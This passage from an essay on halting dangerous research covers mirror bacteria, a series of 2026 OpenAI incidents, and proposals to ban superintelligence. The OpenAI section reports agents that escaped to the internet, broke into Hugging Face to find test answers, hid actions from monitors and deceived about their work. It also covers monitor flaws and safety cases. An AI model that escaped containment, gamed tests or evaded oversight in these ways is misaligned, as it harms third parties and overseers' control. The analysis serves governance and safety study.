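The 2026 policy improves on this in some ways. People will know who sits on the review body and, once a year, what it recommended. A separate NIH rule, in effect since June 2025, also requires university biosafety committees to post their meeting minutes online. But an annual report may arrive after an experiment has begun. The policy doesn't require laboratories to notify their neighbours or answer their objections, and people in other countries have no way to refuse the research. It encourages universities to include local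 people on their review committees, whereas Cambridge required a community member in 1977.

In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya compares the new policy to the care Enrico Fermi took in 1942. Before starting the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi calculated whether it might blow up Chicago. His project was secret, so the people of Chicago could not ask how he had done the calculation. Under the new policy, researchers could take the same care without informing the people who live nearby.

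## Mirror bacteria: a call to stop before anyone can build them

The flu virologists explained their work to the public only after they had made the viruses. In December 2024, another group of biologists, some of whom had been trying to make mirror bacteria, warned about the danger when they thought nobody could make them for at least ten years.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life almost always uses only one of the two forms. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA and RNA from right-handed units.

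Handedness matters because molecules in the body have to fit together to work, just as a glove has to match the hand. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but can't digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. With suitable food, it would grow and divide on its own like an ordinary bacterium. Only a laboratory could make one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

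*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warns that the body's defences might not recognise mirror bacteria. It cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply until they killed their host. They wouldn't need to be adapted to people, so they might also kill other animals and plants.

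Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species that has few natural predators and could spread through soil and water and keep infecting people, livestock and crops.

### The warning in *Science*

The article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. They included Craig Venter, who helped sequence the human genome, and the Harvard geneticist George Church. Some had worked towards creating mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began developing a mirror cell around 2018. Kate Adamala gave up the project in 2023 after learning of the risks, according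 to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the inquiry started when somebody at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the foundation began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study this and other biological dangers.

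Most of the 38 authors say they were sceptical at first, and some abandoned their own research. Both count in their favour by Goldman's tests for choosing between experts. But biologists who remained sceptical had no reason to sign, so the number of authors doesn't show how widely the field agrees.

The authors judged that the capability was likely at least a decade away and would need large investments. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports estimates of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. But co-author Vaughn Cooper thought scientists could do it within a decade with enough money and staff, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

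A 299-page technical report accompanied the article and gave the evidence in detail. It argued that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction, and that losing certain species could disrupt whole ecosystems. Drugs might save some human patients, but nobody could treat all the plants and animals in the wild. The report also considered releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria but, in a passage Hanks quotes in The Debrief, saw "little realistic prospect" that this would prevent the damage.

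The *Science* paper argues that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them.

Adamala and colleagues object even to mirror bacteria that could survive only in a laboratory. The geneticists at Asilomar had relied on bacteria weakened in this way, but Adamala and colleagues think the safeguard would fail here. The bacteria might evolve a way around it, or somebody might remove it on purpose, which would be much easier than making the first mirror bacterium. The failure could then release something that no ecosystem has ever had to resist, rather than the slightly altered gut bacterium that would have escaped at Asilomar.

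### From a warning to a funding ban

In January 2025 the British government held a round table, and in June nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris. In September the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day workshop. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity set up to continue the discussion, requested the workshop. Its advisory committee consists of 11 of the people who wrote the *Science* paper, so those who had raised the alarm also prompted the review, but the workshop did include doubters. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the workshop, lists their objections and does not claim a consensus.

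International bodies mostly supported the call to stop. Alta Charo, a legal scholar who spoke at the workshop, said that UNESCO's bioethics committee had drafted a call for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though nobody could enforce it. In February 2026 the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". A month later *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to set red lines well before anyone could cross them.

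These bodies relied heavily on the 2024 analysis, and WHO repeats its main arguments and timescale, so their agreement adds less support than independent assessments would have.

Funders could act faster than international bodies. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. Britain's main public funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.

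The US funding prohibition of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms, but the government did not mention any of the steps towards creating one. A project that might lead to a mirror organism would probably have to go to the new review body, whose members would have to decide whether the work came too close to creating one.

No government had passed a law banning mirror life when Huxiu published its translated report in September 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends starting on legislation and treaties now because they take so long.

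### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone defends making a mirror bacterium. People disagree about research that stops short of it, because single mirror molecules are useful. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that the body's enzymes break down ordinary protein drugs quickly but can't easily break down mirror versions, which could therefore work for longer. Mirror molecules can't reproduce, and WHO describes them as "not a focus of concern", though it says they may carry some risk.

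Adamala and colleagues would not restrict this work or most research on building ordinary cells from scratch. They would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. That limit seems sensible, since a drug needs only one mirror protein.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It could help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington said it might be one, while the chemist Joel Schneider thought large technical hurdles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a living cell. Another participant, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk.

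Charo warned the workshop that a law that defines "mirror biology" carelessly could outlaw drug research. In the 1990s, she said, some laws against human cloning also banned laboratory work that had nothing to do with making babies. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

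A rule against creating living mirror cells, and nothing earlier, would be narrow and clear, but it would leave little room for error if the last steps turned out to be quick. Stopping before anyone builds a mirror ribosome would be safer, but medicine might lose some benefits. How much it would lose depends on whether chemists can make enough mirror molecules without the ribosome, and WHO thinks better chemical methods could meet the need. A pause at that point would therefore sacrifice fairly little, but a permanent ban on mirror ribosomes isn't justified, given how unsure the experts are about what would come next.

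### Is the danger overstated?

Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so every prediction about one is an inference that could be wrong in several places. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington said that mirror bacteria would be at a competitive disadvantage. Much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, and their rivals have had billions of years to adapt. According to KZ24 News, British government advisers say the mismatch that would hide mirror bacteria from the immune system might also make it harder for them to infect cells.

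Ellington also thought the alarm had come too early. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". On this view, a ban would prevent nothing for a decade or more, but it might immediately make funders and universities nervous enough to turn away harmless drug research.

"Confronting risks of mirror life," the paper in *Science*, responds to the biological objections. Some nutrients have no handedness, and the paper argues that many natural environments, and the insides of animals, contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. A mirror bacterium that competed poorly for food could still spread if almost nothing ate it. It wouldn't need to break into cells to cause an infection, since bacteria can enter through a wound and multiply in the tissue around the cells.

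These answers show that the danger is plausible, but not how likely it is. Michael Kay, a co-author, conceded that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate", IFLScience reports. A sceptic would still need to be very confident to recommend going ahead. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mirror bacterium would escape and spread, and that it would then kill 1% of the world's people. The expected toll would be 80,000 deaths (8 billion × 1/100 × 1/1,000), before counting any damage to crops or wildlife. The main benefit of building the bacteria would be mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

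The objection that a ban is premature is stronger against limits on the early steps than against a ban on the organism itself. If mirror bacteria are decades away, forbidding them would barely affect researchers today. Waiting could make a ban much harder to impose, because by then companies may have invested in the work. John Glass, who worked on a mirror cell with Adamala, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising that its mirror life was completely safe and asking the public to trust it.

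### Testing the case for a halt

If the authors are right about how mirror bacteria would spread, the harm easily meets the first of the five tests. It might be even harder to undo than a flu pandemic, which eventually ends.

The account of how mirror bacteria would cause harm is also credible. It has identifiable steps, some backed by experiments on mirror molecules, and it answers the main objections. The ecological part is the weakest, because experiments on single molecules can't show how an organism would fare in a lake.

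A halt is also likely to lower the risk, at least for now. Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. The work is expensive, nobody is selling a product, and the people with the skills mostly favour stopping. By Sandberg's standards, mirror life looks more like human cloning than like encryption. But the halt will get harder to keep, because chemists will go on improving mirror molecules and other biologists will go on learning to build ordinary cells, and both will make a mirror bacterium cheaper to build. The UN's advisers expect this to widen the range of people who might try. A voluntary agreement among a few laboratories won't bind a newcomer in 15 years, so the halt will eventually need legal force.

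If Adamala and colleagues are right that containment would eventually fail, no milder measure seems adequate for the organism itself. For the steps before it, governments could use milder measures, such as monitoring orders for the key ingredients, as proposed in the *Science* paper, or requiring a review before anyone tries to make a mirror ribosome.

The fifth test, a stated condition for ending the halt, is the difficult one. A condition has been given, but nobody has said what would count as compelling evidence or who would judge it. Charo told the workshop that a 2015 summit on editing human genes had recommended waiting for a "societal consensus" without defining it, which she called a veiled prohibition. Mirror life poses a further problem, because the most direct way to find out whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous is to build one, which the halt forbids.

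Researchers can still learn much without building a mirror bacterium. The feared disaster requires several conditions to hold at once, so a sceptic would need to disprove only one. Workshop participants suggested exposing animals, or small lumps of tissue grown in the laboratory, to mirror components to test the immune response. A strong response would be reassuring, though the result would have to hold for many species, including plants and insects, whose defences scientists understand less well. If such tests kept indicating danger, or were inconclusive, the halt would in practice be permanent, but little would be lost because a mirror bacterium offers so few benefits.

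### Was the warning itself dangerous?

The published warning about mirror bacteria was an information hazard. It showed anyone who wanted to cause mass death that mirror bacteria might be a way to do it. It also had to explain how close scientists were to making them, since readers would otherwise have dismissed the danger as fantasy.

According to Noema, they answered that silence would not have been safe either. The technical report warned that if nobody raised serious concerns, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default. Adamala and Glass had been working on a mirror cell without knowing of the danger, which is good evidence for this. Scientists had also been discussing the risks informally for decades, according to WHO, and Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work.

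Church's remark supports publication only in part. If the methods were already public, the article gave away little that was technical, but it still drew attention to their worst use. The decision to publish is defensible because of its timing. A terrorist who read the article in 2024 couldn't have acted on it, whereas funders could refuse grants straight away. If the warning had come only once mirror bacteria were cheap to make, it would have been far more useful to an attacker and left governments much less time to act.

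The people who called for a stop gave their reasons and evidence long before the risky step and asked critics to respond, which is more than the flu researchers did, but they mainly reached other specialists. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that few non-specialists had heard of mirror life. It urged governments to explain the subject openly and prepare for objections. WHO adds that mirror bacteria could do the most harm in low- and middle-income countries, yet the laboratories, funders and meetings have mostly been in rich ones.

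## OpenAI in 2026: what the public was told, and when training stopped

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria thought nobody would be able to make them for at least ten years. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had much less time. In 2026 its models broke into other organisations' computers, and outsiders usually heard about the danger afterwards. The company halted some of its training twice and cancelled the release of a model, but it decided by itself when to stop and restart.

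The trouble came from agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using other tools. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. An agent with these tools can do harm during training or testing, before it has any customers.

### What happened and who heard about it

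| Event | What OpenAI knew | Who heard, and when | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a Medicare portal, June | Knew by September | Australian government, September | – |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | Signs of unauthorised internet access in late May; made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July; full report, 26 August | Research runs that could reach the internet; use of the main model involved |
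| August training pause | On 7 August, that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | The public, 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run |
| Research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Contained the incident and stopped work | The public, within about a week; restart disclosed on 23 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models, until 1 October |
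| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Internal tests showed more deception than in the previous model | The public, 28 September | The release |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards it puts on its products. The models, acting as agents, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack and, on 16 July, told the public about it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that they were its own.

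The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first warning, and OpenAI gave its explanation after the harm. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the residents around the flu laboratory, because it had no part in the test and could not have refused it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. The leaders of that investigation did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other. They fixed the problems they knew about and let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

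Keeping the tests on hold after 5 July would probably have prevented the intrusion, but it would have delayed one kind of evaluation. OpenAI already had much of the evidence for keeping them on hold, but the people deciding did not have all of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Two employees had also emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The public learned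 of the emails only in late September.

The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The agents took some private data and credentials, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. A company can recover from that, so the intrusion doesn't meet the first test for a halt, which requires severe and irreversible harm. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and it matters more as evidence of what stronger models might do.

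Other organisations heard later. After July, OpenAI began reviewing what its agents had done, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The Australian government heard in September about the June access to a Medicare portal.

### The pauses and the restart

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it hadn't released yet, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its safety rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

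The August announcement came close to explaining the largest run in advance. Before starting the run, OpenAI said what it was changing and admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. Staff would now get an alert within 30 minutes when the monitoring system flagged something worrying. If the alert was serious and they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they would have to pause the activity. But the announcement gave outsiders little evidence they could test. OpenAI said the run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as people intend, but didn't say how much would be enough.

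On 20 September a research model got limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, testing and using its most capable models, and said so within about a week. It started again on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The restart was the risky step, because it ended the halt that was protecting everyone else. The public heard about it 22 days later. By then OpenAI could give a fairly reassuring account. It had set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. It had then fixed the flaws they found and cut its frontier training off from the internet.

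Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a capable agent could find a route with some effort. Outsiders could reasonably have asked about that before 1 October if they had known there was anything to ask about.

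A similar delay had occurred in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI told the public after adding safeguards and restoring limited access.

### Models held back from release

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers. In tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. These details come from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said this was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before.

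OpenAI gave its explanation before customers were at risk, and it protected them by withholding the model. Outsiders still had to rely on the company's own account of the test results. OpenAI stopped the release but hopes to keep training the same underlying model for future versions.

Its rival Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos earlier in the year. Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, an ability Anthropic apparently hadn't aimed for. The company gave access to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix the flaws. It then told the public about the danger and the plan.

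In Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado, who runs the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, objects that Anthropic alone decided to build Mythos and how to contain it. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated the model in April 2026, contrary to her claim that no independent body did. But the institute could test Mythos only after it was built, so the evaluation doesn't resolve her complaint about who decided to build it.

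Anthropic's warning was better timed than OpenAI's, because it came before a general release rather than after an intrusion. The model could still do harm before that release, and Guirado reports that unauthorised users did get access to it. Before training began, Anthropic could have told the public which dangers it would test for and what results would make it stop, though it could hardly have announced an ability it hadn't expected.

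### What the law required

Neither California nor the European Union made a company get permission before training a frontier model in 2026. Both required it to explain some of its risks, but they treated the public and officials differently:

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, no later than its release | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use |
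| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety documents where publication would help control the risk | Notice of very large models; a safety report by the time of release; reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has an audit law too, but its audits begin only in 2028.

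California's law requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* points out. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to models that the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

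Most of the information the public gets under these laws therefore depends on a model being released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release report would have described it.

Incident reports could fill that gap, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes cases that occur in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether the July attack qualifies. If it does, the report goes to a state emergency office, and the law exempts it from public-records requests.

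European law comes closest to imposing a duty on developers before training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will use more than a set amount of computation, which it may know well before training ends. Officials learn that a large model is coming, but the notice doesn't show that training it is safe, and the people at risk don't see the notice.

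### A safety case for a training run

A safety case, which engineers write in other dangerous industries, would go further than this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to adapt safety cases to frontier AI.

Suppose a developer claims that a two-week training run won't damage any computer outside the company. It could support this by claiming that the model can't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it in time if it did. As evidence for the first claim, the developer might provide records of test agents trying and failing to reach the internet. For the second, it might stage some misbehaviour and measure how often its monitoring system detected it and how quickly staff stopped the run.

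If an agent breaks out in one run in 100, and monitoring misses one break-out in ten, then an agent escapes unnoticed in one run in 1,000. As with Fouchier's laboratory precautions, this holds only if the safeguards fail independently. An agent skilled enough to get out may also be skilled enough to hide, and the chance of an unnoticed escape could then be close to one in 100. A reviewer can find this weakness because the developer has written down the structure of the argument.

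A safety case could also have helped in July. It would have stated the assumption that agents couldn't reach the internet, which the May observation had already shown to be false. But someone would still have had to tell the people responsible for the safety case about that observation.

On 28 September, eight days after its second escape, OpenAI published guidelines for making such arguments about its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company be required to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it.

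The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes how the review would work in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who didn't write the safety case would look for flaws in its argument, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If staff didn't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically. After investigating a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

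These are good rules. Dissent creates a duty to answer objections, and separate vetoes make a risky run easier to stop than to start, which helps against the unilateralist's curse. But only people who work for the company or sit on its oversight bodies get the explanation in advance. The public would get the findings of an investigation after something had gone wrong, but the guidelines, as reported, don't promise it the safety case beforehand.

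OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. It doesn't claim it can calculate the Compton constant, the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

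Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully followed them, but still inadequate for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He wants the company to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, for the same reason the flu laboratory should log torn gloves.

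### What outside evaluators could check

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI, examined OpenAI's systems in 2026. METR had already run a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). So OpenAI had let outsiders look at some of its risks before the attack on Hugging Face.

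After the attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out.

OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warning signs in May or the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Outsiders would need to examine both to judge whether the company should have stopped sooner.

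Readers on the forum LessWrong found further limits in the report when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One complains that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They relied on OpenAI's models to read the enormous logs, and mostly used one that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, they found that an AI summary left out how deceptive an agent had been.

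Another reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. This is too harsh on the findings, which include many that embarrassed OpenAI, but it is a fair objection to the arrangement. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for access have a reason to avoid offending it, even if they have no stake in its products. OpenAI did invite these investigators back twice when their first two days proved too short.

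A separate pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each nonprofit examining OpenAI's monitoring system. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and let them use only its devices. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had not verified this.

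OpenAI received the researchers' full 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

The researchers did give OpenAI useful criticism, and a company might reasonably keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret. But once it has fixed the flaw, it should let an evaluator test the fix and publish the result. METR has also called for deeper investigations to trace an agent's misbehaviour to its training and assess whether the proposed remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that these could take months, so shorter inquiries might come first to establish the basic facts.

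Insiders can also check a company, but only if they feel safe disagreeing with it. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. One had helped lead its work on safety cases, and another had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

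OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. In the same statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors on 9 October. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But if employees do become afraid to raise concerns, a colleague assigned to write a dissent may write a mild one.

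### Paying for a pause and judging its end

OpenAI can point to sacrifices it has made for caution. It says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. It also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had the better model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says its new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to go ahead safely.

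These costs are evidence that the company was sincere. A business that only wanted to look careful could have published the guidelines and kept training. In addition, 394 of its employees had signed a petition to slow the development of frontier AI. The costs don't show that the pauses were long enough, because a company can spend a great deal and still underestimate the danger.

Critics reply that OpenAI judged itself at every stage. It chose which runs to stop, what evidence would be enough and when to resume. Its November post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. But the post says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's own advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. On Lazar's view of authority, even making these decisions well would not give the company a right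 to make them for everyone else.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that OpenAI, in his view, starts by assuming that training must continue and then tries to keep incidents few. He thinks the company should start by guaranteeing that training won't interfere with other people's systems, even if it finds such a guarantee hard to give. An absolute guarantee may be impossible, but other businesses can fairly expect OpenAI to show that its precautions work before it puts them at risk again.

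At the end of September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. Unlike Hugging Face, a court could say no, but halting only OpenAI might let competitors move ahead. The request also combined the escapes with complaints about selling ChatGPT to children, though the two problems call for different remedies.

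The September halt met the third of the five tests, since OpenAI used it to find and fix real flaws. It did much worse on the fifth, which requires a stated condition that outsiders can verify. Before 1 October, OpenAI could have said which attacks its systems had to withstand, let METR or another evaluator run those attacks, and published the result without the technical details. This might have added a week or two to an 11-day pause, but people outside the company would have known why it was safe to start again.

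## The proposal to prohibit superintelligence

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and the company decided when to end them. Others have wanted a longer halt that no company could end by itself. In 2023 they asked for a six-month halt. By September 2026, two members of the US Congress had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use that time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts to check that everyone followed them. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

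No leading laboratory paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't commit them to stopping anything.

The next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed length. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public has clearly given its support, which the Statement calls "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people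 signed the statement.

The Statement covers less than the letter because it would still let companies build better models short of superintelligence. Its preamble, reprinted in Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

### Could anyone meet the two conditions?

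Scientific consensus can be measured if someone first decides what to measure. For example, a national academy could survey AI researchers anonymously every year about a specific plan for building superintelligence, and treat the first condition as met once 90% of them put the chance of permanently losing control below 1 in 10,000. Critics could dispute every part of this. Many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that would profit if the condition were met. And if losing control would kill everyone, a 1 in 10,000 chance still means 800,000 expected deaths.

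Researchers are far from such a consensus. The survey that AI Impacts cites found a median estimate of 5% to 10% for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The condition could be met in principle, since physicists came close to such agreement about the Large Hadron Collider, but AI researchers have no comparably tested theory to rely on.

The words "will be done" make the condition even harder to meet, because researchers might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company racing its competitors would follow it. Their consensus would have to cover the company's conduct as well as the science, so somebody would have to inspect the company.

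The second condition, public buy-in, is easier to mismeasure than the first. According to Mowshowitz, the Statement's organisers reported polling in which 64% agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. This suggests that many people want a prohibition now, but a campaign's own poll should be read with some caution. Few people will object to waiting until something is safe, and a question that mentioned cures for disease or competition with China might get a different answer. The 64% could also include people who never want superintelligence, and so would never supply the buy-in, along with people who would accept a safe one.

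A poll also gives people little time to think. A panel like the Cambridge review board, followed by a vote in an elected legislature, would be a much better test of whether the public accepted the risk, though it would still leave out people in other countries.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the issue of consent when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. If he is right, the companies are risking other people's lives without their agreement. Public buy-in would let people consent as a group, though the minority who voted no would still face the risk. A ban has a similar problem, because it makes a dying patient who would gladly take the risk wait for everyone else.

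### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

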